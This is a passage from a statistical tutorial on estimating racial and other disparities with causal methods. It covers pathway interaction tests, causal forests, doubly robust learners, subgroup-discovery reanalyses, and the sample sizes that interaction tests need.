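With many confounders and mediators, an analyst cannot fill in the formula from a small table. Plečko uses gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the risk of death and the probability of belonging to each group. Errors in these predictions can bias the result, so Plečko corrects it with an *influence function*, which measures how much each patient's record affects the estimate. For $E[Y_{1,W_0} \mid X=0]$, one term of the correction is

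$$\frac{\mathbf{1}(X=1)}{P(X=0)} \cdot \frac{P(X=0 \mid Z,W)}{P(X=1 \mid Z,W)}\,\big(Y - \mu(1,Z,W)\big),$$

where $\mu(1,Z,W)$ is the predicted risk for a minority patient of that age and severity. The term takes the prediction error for each minority patient and gives it more weight if most similar patients belong to the majority. If only 1% of similar patients are in the minority, the middle fraction is 99, so a single unexpected death can change the estimate noticeably. This is why overlap matters in practice.

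Plečko also uses *10-fold cross-fitting*. This divides the patients into ten parts and makes predictions for each part with models trained on the other nine, so no patient's outcome influences their own prediction. If the predictions are also good enough, the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which allows ordinary confidence intervals and p-values.

### What a zero does not show

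If the assumptions hold, a nonzero term means there is a corresponding pathway interaction. However, a term can be zero even when ethnicity and severity interact.

Plečko illustrates this with a small model in which the outcome is a score. Two subgroups, $Z=0$ and $Z=1$, are equally common in both groups. Majority patients always have the mediator and minority patients never do, so $W = 1-X$. The outcome is

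$$Y = (2Z-1)\,X\,W,$$

which is $+XW$ in the subgroup $Z=1$ and $-XW$ in the subgroup $Z=0$.

In the subgroup $Z=1$, changing $X$ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 1 if the mediator stays at its majority level, and by 0 if the mediator is at its minority level. The direct–indirect interaction is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. In the subgroup $Z=0$ every sign flips, and the interaction is +1. The average is exactly zero. (Plečko subtracts in the opposite order in this example, which swaps the two signs.)

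The example makes a valid point about definitions, but no dataset from this model could reveal the interaction, even within subgroups. Minority patients never have the mediator, so there is no overlap, and $XW$ is zero for everyone. If instead 90% of majority patients and 10% of minority patients have the mediator, the interactions are −0.8 and +0.8. They still cancel on average, but a large enough dataset would reveal them within each subgroup.

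Similarly, the overall direct–indirect interaction in a hospital could be near zero if staff were slower to treat severely ill minority patients over 65 but quicker to treat younger ones. An analyst who has reason to expect opposite effects should therefore test the interaction separately in subgroups chosen in advance. Plečko shows that this is valid for subgroups defined by confounders, such as age. It doesn't work for subgroups defined by a mediator, such as severity on arrival, because estimating the interaction there would require much stronger assumptions.

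A pathway interaction also requires the pathways to exist. If both groups arrived equally ill, the direct–indirect interaction would be zero even if every extra minority death occurred among the severely ill. If both groups had the same age distribution, the total–confounded interaction would be zero however much the effect of ethnicity varied with age. Tests for pathway interactions are therefore a poor way to screen for subgroups, because they assess whether variation in effects contributes to the overall disparity through a difference between the groups. The ordinary interaction tests described earlier check for the variation itself.

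### Results on simulated and real data

Plečko first tried the tests on five simulated models whose true interactions were known. For each model, a program generated 100 datasets at each of six sizes, from 500 to 8,000 records, and ran five tests on each dataset. The tests covered the two interactions in Theorem 1 and the three components of the total–confounded interaction.

When an interaction is absent, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They looked roughly even, and about 5% of the tests gave a false positive at the 5% level, as expected. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected an even spread (p < 0.001). This is probably not a serious problem, because the simulations produced 7,800 p-values for absent interactions, enough for the test to detect trivial deviations. The test also assumes that the p-values are independent, but many of them came from the same datasets.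 However, with 100 datasets per setting, a false-positive rate of 8% in one setting would be hard to distinguish from 5%.

When an interaction was present, the tests generally detected it more often as the datasets grew, but some interactions remained hard to detect even with 8,000 records. In the fifth model, the direct–indirect interaction is hard to detect because its average is close to zero, although almost everyone has an interaction. According to the model's equations, each person's interaction is 0.2 times a confounder that is positive for about half the population and negative for the rest.

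Plečko then ran the same five tests on ten real datasets:

| Dataset | Comparison | Records | Interactions significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race and reoffending | 7,214 | None |
| US Census 2018 | Sex and income | 20,000 | Total–confounded, direct–indirect |
| UCI Credit | Sex and missed card payments | 30,000 | None |
| MIMIC-IV | Race and death in intensive care | 38,844 | Total–confounded, indirect–confounded |
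| HELOC | Late payments and credit performance | 10,459 | Total–confounded, direct–indirect, direct–confounded |
| UCI Adult | Education and income | 48,842 | Direct–indirect |
| UCI Wine Quality | Alcohol content and quality | 6,497 | Total–confounded |
| UCI Bank Marketing | Housing loan and buying a deposit | 45,211 | None |
| UCI Obesity | Family history and body mass index | 2,111 | Direct–indirect |
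| BRFSS Diabetes | Physical activity and diabetes | 20,000 | None |

Ten of the 50 tests were significant. If no interactions existed, an average of 2.5 would be significant by chance. Three remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

Plečko concludes that the simpler decomposition may often be enough. These results only weakly support that conclusion, since the tests can miss interactions that are small or cancel out. They are even weaker evidence about discrimination, because only four of the datasets compare people by race or sex.

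The results also depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. In their 2025 reanalysis, Plečko and colleagues used the same number of patients from the same Boston intensive-care database but treated chronic illness as a mediator instead of a confounder, among other changes. The total–confounded interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.11), but the direct–indirect interaction was significant (p = 0.02).

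### The problem of two worlds

The most controversial assumption, *cross-world independence*, concerns outcomes such as $Y_{1,W_0}$, the outcome a patient would have as a member of the minority but with the severity they would have had as a member of the majority. To estimate the average of this outcome, an analyst must assume that, among patients of the same age, the severity they would have as members of the majority is unrelated to their risk of death, at any given severity, as members of the minority. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* points out that no experiment can guarantee this assumption and no data can refute it.

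The cross-world independence assumption can fail even when there is no ordinary confounding. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by helping people walk faster. A gene slows walking in people who do not have the operation and causes worse scarring in those who do. The gene affects quality of life only through walking speed in people who do not have the operation, and it does not affect walking speed in those who do. It therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group, but it links a person's walking speed without the operation to the same person's quality of life with it.

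An analyst can see how much the estimate depends on the assumption by removing it. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for the range of direct effects that are consistent with the data when the exposure, mediator and outcome each have two values. For the two age bands in the invented hospital, the direct effect among majority patients could be anywhere from −6 to +12 points, even with unlimited data, so the estimate of 0.75 points depends entirely on the assumption. The range is so wide because the data can't show whether the patients who would arrive severely ill as members of the majority are also the ones who would die as members of the minority.

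*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) reports a similar result for a real study. Without cross-world assumptions, the range of possible values for the indirect effect was wide and included zero.

One response is to estimate "interventional" effects instead, which replace the severity each patient would have had in another world with a random draw from the severities of real patients. The 6.75% is then the death rate that would result if majority patients faced the minority's direct risks and their severity were drawn at random from majority patients of the same age. That seems sufficient for a director planning a programme, who needs to know the distribution of severity, not how severe one patient's illness would have been in another world.

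The total–confounded interaction avoids the problem because it uses only $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, neither of which combines two counterfactual worlds. It is therefore the safer of the two tests in Algorithm 1.

### Causes that severity and death share

Estimating the direct–indirect interaction also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both severity and death. This is hard to believe in a hospital. Suppose that majority patients who arrive severely ill are mostly frail, while many minority patients arrive severely ill because they waited too long to see a doctor. If the hospital doesn't record frailty, comparing equally ill patients means comparing frail majority patients with sturdier minority patients, which makes the direct effect of being in the minority look less harmful than it is. If the distortion differs between severe and mild cases, it also produces a false interaction or hides a real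 one.

Randomizing both the exposure and the mediator would remove the confounding, but it would also remove the exposure's effect on the mediator, which the indirect effect depends on.

Measuring the shared cause is not always enough either. Andrews and Didelez explain that the usual formula fails if the exposure affects the shared cause. Access to a family doctor is a likely example, because ethnicity affects access, and access may affect both how ill patients are on arrival and how well they recover. The formula fails because a patient's access in one world is related to the same patient's access in the other, which violates cross-world independence.

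If the hospital has recorded access, Plečko's method can handle this by treating access and severity together as one block of mediators. But a significant direct–indirect interaction then does not show whether access or severity is responsible.

### Dropping a term that is too small to detect

The weakest step in Algorithm 1 seems to be dropping terms that are not significant. In the invented hospital, a simple calculation from the table of risks gives p-values of about 0.13 for the direct–indirect interaction and 0.30 for the total–confounded one. The algorithm would drop both and report 0.75 + 1.75 + 0.8 = 3.3 points, leaving 0.7 points of the 4-point disparity unexplained. The test might detect these interactions in a larger hospital, but with 5,000 patients it has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the direct–indirect one.

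Dropping the interaction term is less harmful in Plečko's method than in a regression, where removing a product term changes the other coefficients. Plečko estimates each part separately, so the remaining parts keep their meaning and confidence intervals. But in Pearl and Mackenzie's drug example, researchers who dropped the interaction because their study was too small to detect it would report direct and indirect effects of about zero for a drug that works.

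The interaction can also be the most useful part for deciding what to do. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction can contain important clinical information, though researchers often treat it as a nuisance. In the hospital, the 0.5 points would disappear if minority patients arrived no more ill than majority patients, or if staff removed the extra risk for the severely ill. A director who doesn't see the interaction term would underestimate the benefit of both programmes.

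It would be better to report all five parts with their confidence intervals, whatever the tests show. An analyst who wants only three parts can use the older reversed formula. It adds the 0.5 points to the indirect part and the 0.2 points to the confounded part, so the total is still 4.

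## Estimating conditional effects and searching for subgroups

An interaction test requires someone to name the subgroup first. The director can test whether the gap varies with age or with route of admission. But the largest gap might be among older emergency patients who live alone and have no family doctor, and nobody may think to test that combination. Machine-learning methods can search thousands of combinations. Researchers developed most of them to find which patients benefit from a treatment, then applied them to disparities by substituting race for the treatment variable.

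### Conditional effects and conditional differences

Let $V$ be a list of patient characteristics and $v$ one particular profile, such as a woman over 65 who arrives as an emergency. The *conditional effect* of ethnicity for that profile is

$$\tau(v) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid V=v].$$

The data directly show only a conditional difference:

$$d(v) = E[Y \mid X=1, V=v] - E[Y \mid X=0, V=v].$$

The two are equal if no unmeasured confounding remains among patients with the same profile and ethnicity does not affect any of the characteristics in $V$. A randomized trial that records $V$ before treatment meets both conditions, but a study of ethnicity may meet neither.

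In the invented hospital, the 4-point gap among older patients is an effect of ethnicity if age is the only confounder. If the analyst adds severity on arrival to $V$, the gaps become 5 points among the severely ill and zero among everyone else. These gaps are at most direct effects, because they leave out the harm of arriving sicker.

Software usually labels all such estimates "treatment effects". In *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, Huynh, Ngo and Tran (2026) use the more careful term "covariate-standardized stratum contrast", meaning a difference between two groups after accounting for other characteristics. They don't call it the effect of an intervention because nobody can change metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure and raised blood sugar, separately from its components. Their term would also suit most estimates about race.

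A conditional effect is an average over a group of patients, and Bi and colleagues stress that it is not any one patient's effect. An effect of 4 percentage points among older patients could mean that belonging to the minority raises each one's risk of death by 4 points, or that it kills 4 in 100 and makes no difference to the rest.

### Virtual twins

Jared Foster, Jeremy Taylor and Stephen Ruberg proposed the *virtual twins* method for drug trials in 2011. An analyst trains a model to predict the outcome from the treatment and the patient's characteristics. The analyst then uses the model to predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, as if the patient had a twin who differed only in treatment, and fits a small decision tree to the differences between the two predictions. Each end point, or leaf, of the tree is a subgroup with a simple description, such as "over 65 and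 admitted as an emergency".

In studies of disparities, the two predictions are for the same patient, once as a member of each group. *Use of machine learning to examine disparities*, for example, uses the method to study whether people complete addiction treatment.

The tree describes the model's predictions, not the patients' outcomes, so any flaw in the model also affects the tree. If race is one of 30 inputs and predicts little on its own, the model may hardly use it, which shrinks the predicted gaps towards zero. Training a separate model for each group avoids this problem, but unrelated errors in the two models can look like variation in the gap. *Predicting Treatment Responses in Patients With Osteoarthritis* trains separate models for a drug and a placebo, and repeatedly resamples the data to correct the estimated effect in the selected subgroup, which a search tends to exaggerate.

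### Causal forests

An ordinary decision tree splits patients so that their outcomes differ as much as possible. In the hospital it would soon split by age, because older patients die far more often. A *causal tree* splits them so that the gap between the groups differs as much as possible. In its simplest form, it chooses the split with the largest value of

$$n_L\, n_R\, (\hat\tau_L - \hat\tau_R)^2,$$

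where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of patients on the two sides and $\hat\tau_L$ and $\hat\tau_R$ are the gaps.

Splitting the hospital's patients by age gives 2,400 × 2,600 × 0.02², or about 2,500. Splitting transfers from everyone else gives 450 × 4,550 × 0.063², or about 8,100, so the tree would split off the transfers. But only eight minority transfers died, so the 10-point gap among transfers has a standard error of about 5 points. A search for the largest difference will often pick a gap that is large partly by chance.

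*Honest* trees deal with this by randomly dividing the patients into two halves, using one to choose the splits and the other to estimate the gap in each leaf. If chance inflated the transfer gap in the first half, there is no reason to expect the same in the second.

A *causal forest* combines many honest trees, each grown on a different random sample of the patients. To estimate the gap for profile $v$, it gives each patient $i$ a weight $\alpha_i(v)$ that reflects how often the patient falls in the same leaf as that profile. The estimate is

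$$\hat\tau(v) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(v)\,\big(X_i - \hat e(V_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat m(V_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(v)\,\big(X_i - \hat e(V_i)\big)^2}.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the predicted probability of belonging to the minority and $\hat m$ is the risk of death predicted without using ethnicity. Subtracting these predictions removes the part of the gap that comes from measured differences between the groups.

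Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proved that such estimates approach the true conditional effect as the data grow, and showed how to calculate confidence intervals. The proof assumes no unmeasured confounding. Honest splitting protects against chance patterns but not against unmeasured confounding.

### A doubly robust learner, step by step

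Edward Kennedy's *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) takes a different approach, called the DR-learner. It turns each patient's record into a score whose average equals the effect, and then looks for characteristics that predict the score. *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023) sets out the steps, which for the hospital would be:

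1. Divide the patients at random into three parts.
2. In the first part, train a model of $e(v)$, the probability that a patient with profile $v$ belongs to the minority.
3. In the second part, train models of $\mu_1(v)$ and $\mu_0(v)$, the risks of death for minority and majority patients with that profile.
4. For each patient in the third part, calculate the score
$$\varphi = \mu_1(V) - \mu_0(V) + \frac{X - e(V)}{e(V)\,[1-e(V)]}\,\big(Y - \mu_X(V)\big).$$
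5. Train a model that predicts $\varphi$ from the patient's characteristics. Its prediction for profile $v$ is the estimated effect.
6. Repeat the procedure with the three parts in different roles and average the results.

The score starts with the predicted gap and corrects it using the error in the prediction for the patient's own group. Suppose one in five patients with a certain profile belongs to the minority, and the true risks of death are 14% for minority patients and 10% for majority patients. If the models are right, a minority patient who dies has a score of 0.04 + 5 × 0.86 = 4.34, and one who survives has a score of 0.04 − 5 × 0.14 = −0.66. Neither score is meaningful for an individual patient, but the scores average 0.04, the true gap of 4 percentage points.

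Now suppose the outcome models miss the gap and predict 10% for both groups. The minority patients' scores then average 5 × (0.14 − 0.10) = 0.20, and the majority patients' scores average zero. Because one patient in five belongs to the minority, the overall average is still 0.04. The correct membership probability has made up for the wrong outcome models. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the membership probability or the outcome models are correct, as *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) explains.

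In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. Kennedy showed that the extra error this causes is at most proportional to the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. A doubly robust estimate can still be biased by a confounder missing from the data. If the hospital did not record frailty, for example, none of the models could include it.

### Profiles that exist in only one group

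All of these methods require overlap, meaning that every profile must include patients from both groups. This becomes harder as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 profiles, which is more than the number of minority patients in the hospital.

If everyone who needs an interpreter belongs to the minority, the data include no majority patients who need one, so they can't show how such a patient would fare as a member of the majority. A virtual-twins model will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from majority patients who speak the local language, and its output won't flag the extrapolation. The DR-learner gives more warning, because its scores become extreme when $e(v)$ is close to 0 or 1.

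Huynh and colleagues had this problem in data on 1,306 people from a US health survey. Their main method estimated that a marker of liver scarring was 15.3 percentage points more common in people with metabolic syndrome. Their doubly robust check gave −11.3 points with a standard error of 35.4. They attribute this to having few people in some combinations of race and metabolic syndrome. Statin use also differed so much between the two groups that leaving it out of the adjustment cut the main estimate to 7.8 points.

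The usual remedy is to look at the predicted probabilities of group membership and drop the profiles that occur almost entirely in one group. The results then apply only to the remaining patients, so the analyst has to report who was dropped. If racial segregation has left a district with almost no majority residents, a comparison of similar patients will exclude the district's minority patients, whose care segregation may have affected most.

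### Testing the pattern on other patients

A forest predicts different gaps for different patients even when the true gap is the same for everyone. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, shows this with simulated data in which the treatment affects no one. When they sorted people into bands by a random forest's predicted effects and averaged the predictions within each band, the bands appeared to differ greatly. Estimates based on the outcomes of people not used to train the forest were much closer to the true effect of zero.

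They propose two checks on such held-out data. One is a calibration test, which finds the *best linear predictor* of the true effect from the predicted effect $S(V)$. A common version is the regression

$$Y - \hat m(V) = \beta_1\, \bar S\,\big(X - \hat e(V)\big) + \beta_2\, \big(S(V) - \bar S\big)\big(X - \hat e(V)\big) + \text{error},$$

where $\bar S$ is the average predicted effect. If $\beta_2$ is 1, the predicted differences between patients are the right size on average. A value between 0 and 1 means that the predictions exaggerate them, and a value above 1 means that they understate them. If $\beta_2$ is 0, the predictions say nothing about whose gap is larger, so rejecting $\beta_2 = 0$ is evidence of heterogeneity. Huynh and colleagues got 3.42 (p < 0.001), which suggests real variation that their model captured only partly.

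A calibration test may fail because the gap is the same for everyone or because the model was too poor to find the variation. Even a successful test does not validate any particular subgroup.

For the other check, the analyst sorts the held-out patients by predicted gap, divides them into, say, five equal bands and estimates the actual average gap in each. The check is informative because nothing guarantees that the actual gaps rise from band to band, as *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) points out. The analyst can then compare the characteristics of patients in the top and bottom bands, which *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) calls classification analysis. The original method was for randomized experiments, and *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) extends it to data in which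 nobody assigned the treatment, which includes any data on race.

The most direct check, and the easiest to explain to a hospital board, is to write down the rule that defines the subgroup and measure the gap among patients who meet it but were not in the data used to find it. Patients from a later year or a different hospital are best, because a random half of the same records shares any peculiarities of that hospital and period.

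Holding patients back leaves fewer deaths for each estimate, though. Half of the invented hospital's records contain about 50 minority deaths, or about 10 in each of five bands. The result also depends on which patients fall in which half. Huynh and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten random seeds, which changed the random steps in their method, and the estimates ranged from 8.3 to 21.0 points. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* develops the statistical theory for combining results from many splits, so that analysts need not rely on one.

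### A causal forest against 49 simple tests

The reanalysis of the VANISH trial, in which vasopressin seemed to harm patients with high blood potassium, compared a causal forest with ordinary interaction tests on the same 408 patients. Van Vogt and colleagues separately tested each of 49 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.001. Only potassium met this threshold, with a p-value of 0.0004. Ischaemic heart disease (0.024) and cancer (0.033) would have met the uncorrected threshold.

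Potassium was also the most common first split in the forest's trees. But the forest's calibration test gave only weak evidence of heterogeneity. The slope $\beta_2$ was 0.73, reasonably close to 1, but its p-value was 0.124. When Van Vogt and colleagues replaced the individual measurements with summary scores of how ill each patient was, the slope fell to −7.73 (p = 0.99), and the forest no longer showed any sign of heterogeneity.

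These results are compatible. The calibration test assesses predictions that a forest learned from 49 characteristics in a small trial, and most of those characteristics probably contributed only noise. A test of potassium alone avoids that noise. If an effect depends mainly on one characteristic already on the list, simple tests with a correction for multiple testing will often do better than a forest. A forest is more useful when the effect depends on a combination of characteristics that nobody listed, but this trial offers little evidence about that case.

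The forest did add a cut-off, 4.68 mmol/L, the average point at which its trees split on potassium. It lies inside the normal range of 3.5 to 5.5, so doctors would probably not have chosen it. To check the method, Van Vogt and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials in which the effect changed at 4.68. The forest's cut-offs averaged 4.67, and 95% of them were between 4.52 and 4.81.

That was an easy test, because each simulated trial had 1,000 patients and only two characteristics. It also assumed that the treatment's effect changed suddenly. If vasopressin became gradually more harmful as potassium rose, the trees would still split somewhere, and their average would still look like a threshold. Van Vogt and colleagues advise against using any such subgroup to guide treatment until other studies have confirmed it.

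### Waits for opioid treatment

In *Using machine learning to advance disparities research*, Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied virtual twins to racial differences in access to addiction treatment. They used records of 941,286 opioid treatment episodes among Black and White clients in publicly funded US programmes from 2015 to 2017. The outcome was whether the client waited at least a day to start treatment.

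After comparing three types of model, they trained a random forest on a fifth of the episodes, using race and 28 other characteristics. They used the forest to predict the probability of a wait for each remaining episode, once with race set to Black and once with race set to White, and fitted a tree to the differences. The national tree split mostly by state, so they fitted separate trees for California and Maryland, which had the most episodes.

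In California, the largest predicted gap was 5.9 points, among clients entering long-term residential or outpatient care who were not homeless and had been referred by an employer, another community organization or a health-care provider outside addiction services. (A fourth condition concerned the type of criminal-justice referral and included "unknown".) In Maryland, the largest was 3.4 points, among clients in detoxification, short-term residential or ordinary outpatient care who had more than one earlier treatment episode, received medication such as methadone and had used their main drug in the past month.

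Kong and colleagues then compared the actual waits:

| Episodes | Black clients who waited | White clients who waited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.2% | 32.2% | −12.0 points |
| California, all | 12.8% | 16.7% | −3.9 points |
| California, subgroup | 27.5% (117 of 426) | 18.1% (920 of 5,084) | +9.4 points |
| Maryland, all | 10.0% | 13.2% | −3.2 points |
| Maryland, subgroup | 18.3% (1,435 of 7,833) | 11.6% (1,767 of 15,204) | +6.7 points |

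They describe these subgroups as the most vulnerable to racial disparities, but Black clients waited less often than White clients nationally and in both states. The subgroups are therefore exceptions to the overall gap rather than places where a general disadvantage is concentrated. One leaf of the California tree, with 5% of the episodes, had a predicted gap of 6.7 points in Black clients' favour, which is larger than the gap in the "most vulnerable" subgroup.

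Part of the national gap arises because Black and White clients were treated in different places. We can infer from the published percentages that about 42% of Black clients' episodes were in Maryland, compared with 15% of White clients' episodes, and waits were much rarer there than nationally (12% against 30%). If we divide the country into California, Maryland and everywhere else, and weight the gap in each area by its share of Black clients' episodes, the difference in location accounts for about 5 of the 12 percentage points. Black clients still waited less often than White clients in all three areas.

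Kong and colleagues reply that the raw comparison ignores confounding. Outside Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and Washington, DC, their forest predicted that Black clients were about half a percentage point more likely to wait than similar White clients. This estimate may differ from the raw gap partly because the forest properly adjusted for confounding and partly because it made little use of race.

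The adjustment is also questionable. Kong and colleagues interpret the predicted gap as the part of the difference due only to being Black, but the forest held fixed the service setting and whether the client received medication. A wait can affect both. Someone who faces a queue for a residential place may accept an outpatient place that is available immediately, and then appear in the data as an outpatient client who did not wait. Comparing clients in the same setting could therefore hide a real disadvantage or create a false one.

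The data also leave out anyone who gave up before treatment started. Kong and colleagues expect few such people because only 1.5% of episodes involved a wait of more than 30 days, but that figure includes only people who started treatment.

Both subgroup gaps have very small p-values, about 0.000003 in California and even smaller in Maryland, but Kong and colleagues calculated them on each state's full data, including the episodes that trained the forest. They could have run a cleaner test on the other episodes alone, because the tree used only predictions for those episodes and never their actual waits. The p-values also treat every episode as a separate person, but some people in the Maryland subgroup probably appear more than once, since all of them had been in treatment at least twice before.

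The Maryland result is more important than the California one. If Black clients in each subgroup had waited as rarely as White clients, there would have been about 525 fewer waits in Maryland and about 40 fewer in California. The Maryland result deserves a follow-up, starting with the clinics. The data did not record how many places each clinic had, and a few crowded methadone clinics with mostly Black clients could produce the whole gap. Adding places at those clinics would reduce waits, whether or not any clinic treated its clients unequally.

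### Searches built for disparities

Newer methods start from the difference between two groups instead of borrowing a search for patients who respond to a drug. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, look for the subgroup $s$ with the highest value of

$$G(s)^{\gamma}\, D(s) - \lambda\, C(s).$$

$D(s)$ measures how much the two groups' outcomes differ within the subgroup. $G(s)$ measures how much of each group the subgroup covers, and $\gamma$ sets how much this coverage matters. $C(s)$ measures how strongly the outcome still depends on other characteristics within the subgroup, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this dependence.

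The penalty favours subgroups in which the gap comes only from the direct effect. In the invented hospital, patients aged 65 or over have a 4-point gap, but their risk of death depends heavily on severity, so $C$ is large. Among those who are also severely ill, the risk is 35% for minority patients and 30% for majority patients, and nothing else in the example predicts death. $C$ is therefore zero, and the 5-point gap is a direct effect. Xu and Vreeken prove that, if a group difference works entirely through the measured characteristics, no subgroup can have a gap when $C$ is zero, so finding such a subgroup is evidence of a direct effect.

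However, if staff did not record frailty, a subgroup could have a $C$ of zero even though its gap comes entirely from frailty. A high $\lambda$ also steers the search away from gaps that exist because minority patients arrive sicker, so the choice of $\lambda$ partly determines which kind of disparity the analyst will find.

The penalty seems to improve the estimates. On a standard benchmark with simulated outcomes, the method's average error was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it. The average error was 2.17 for a causal forest and 1.19 for a more complex method that does not produce simple rules. In COVID-19 data from two New York hospitals, the method found that men died much more often than women among patients with diabetes who were not Black and had neither hypertension nor cerebrovascular disease. Xu and Vreeken call such results hypotheses. The algorithm finds one subgroup at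 a time and includes no significance test, so anyone using it needs held-out data.

Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, search for pairs. One half of each pair is a subgroup that people cannot choose to join, such as unmarried adults born in the United States. The other half is something changeable, such as having private insurance. The score for a pair is the difference between the two groups in the effect of the changeable factor:

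$$\frac{\big|\,\text{effect in group 1} - \text{effect in group 2}\,\big|}{\text{largest possible outcome}}.$$

The program selects up to five pairs with high scores. In the experiments, each subgroup had to cover at least 5% of the data and could not overlap too much with the others. The approach is close to Holland's position, since race or sex only identifies people for whom something else has a different effect.

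One of the three datasets is a US medical survey of 13,528 people, in which men were less likely than others to feel nervous frequently. The program looked for subgroups where the reverse was true. For unmarried, US-born adults whose doctors had not advised them to exercise, it estimated that private insurance raised the chance of frequent nervousness by 10.8 percentage points in men and 7.5 in others. It seems more likely that people with private insurance differ in ways the analysis missed than that the insurance made them nervous.

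Blau and colleagues state that all the reported effects are significant at the 5% level. But the explanation depends on the difference between two effects, and both can differ significantly from zero without differing significantly from each other. The method also takes the causal diagram as given. With two diagrams from standard algorithms, the scores varied more, but many of the explanations stayed the same.

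In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) first split a disparity into direct, indirect and confounded parts. They then use a causal forest to estimate the direct effect for each person and sort people into four bands by the size of that effect. They tried this on income data and on 466,566 mortgage records from Washington State, but not on clinical data.

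The split can reveal a gap that is hard to see in the totals. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants was only 0.5 percentage points lower than for other applicants, but the estimated direct effect was 3 points against Asian applicants, and the other pathways partly offset it. But credit history was not among the variables, so the "direct" effect includes any influence it had.

The bands are harder to trust. In the comparison of White and non-White applicants, the forest predicted that being White slightly lowered the chance of acceptance in the lowest band. Lenders accepted White applicants 5 points more often in that band, 2 points less often in the second, and 3 and 10 points more often in the third and fourth. These raw gaps include the indirect and confounded parts, so they do not prove the forest wrong. But Kohankhaki and colleagues use the forest's predictions to identify the people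 whom race affects most, without estimating the direct effect in each band from held-out applicants. Without that estimate, the four bands show how the forest's predictions vary, which may differ from how the effect of race varies.

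## Small subgroups, power and multiple testing

Dividing patients into more subgroups leaves fewer deaths in each. This makes the gap within each subgroup hard to measure, and the difference between two gaps even harder.

### How many patients an interaction needs

Suppose that half of a hospital's $N$ patients belong to the minority, and that half of each group are older. This gives four cells of $N/4$ patients. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome, assumed to be the same in every cell. The average gap compares one half of the patients with the other, so its standard error is

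$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction is the gap among older patients minus the gap among younger ones. It combines four averages, each from a quarter of the patients, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

This standard error is twice as large as the average gap's, and halving a standard error takes four times as many patients. Detecting an interaction as large as the average gap therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the gap itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized the 16-fold figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

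If the average gap is 4 points, an interaction half that size means gaps of 5 and 3 points in the two subgroups, and an interaction of the same size means gaps of 6 and 2. If the gaps are 8 and 0, the interaction is twice the average gap and takes no more patients to detect than the average gap does. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, where a trial needs 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

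Whether 16 is the right number for disparities depends on how much they vary. In a longer follow-up, Gelman (2023) defends "half the size" as a baseline for effects that are fairly stable across people. Some disparities are not stable, such as the race gap in the catheterization experiment, which appeared only among women. But an analyst searching a long list of subgroups with no particular reason to suspect any of them should probably expect small interactions.

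The calculation so far assumes groups of equal size. If the minority's share of patients is $q$, the variance of the average gap is $\sigma^2/[N q(1-q)]$. The product $q(1-q)$ falls from 0.25 with an even split to 0.0384 with a 4% minority, so every comparison then needs 6.5 times as many patients. The table shows the total number of patients needed for 80% power when about 7% of patients die.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Minority share 50% | Minority share 4% |
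|---|---|---|
| An average gap of 4 points | 1,225 | 8,000 |
| Subgroup gaps of 6 and 2 points | 4,900 | 31,900 |
| Subgroup gaps of 5 and 3 points | 19,600 | 127,600 |

Adding majority patients hardly improves precision. When the minority makes up 4% of the sample, 96% of the variance of the estimated difference comes from the minority's average, so even a million extra majority patients would reduce the standard error by only about 2%.

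### Why weak tests exaggerate

The hospital with 1,225 patients and an even split has 80% power to detect the average gap of 4 points. If the gap is really 5 points in one subgroup and 3 in the other, the interaction is 2 points and its standard error is 2.9. By Gelman's calculation, the power to detect it is only 10%.

An estimate must be at least 5.6 points from zero to be significant, so every significant result is far from the true value. Those with the right sign average about 7 points, more than three times the true value. About 4% of significant results have the wrong sign and would lead the hospital to focus on the age band with the smaller gap.

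With a 4% minority share and the same 1,225 patients, power falls to about 6%. The significant estimates are more than eight times too large on average, and about one in five has the wrong sign. These figures are rough because the normal approximation works poorly with only 49 minority patients. When a small study finds a significant effect, it is more likely that chance inflated the estimate than that the effect is large.

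### Twenty tests and twelve star signs

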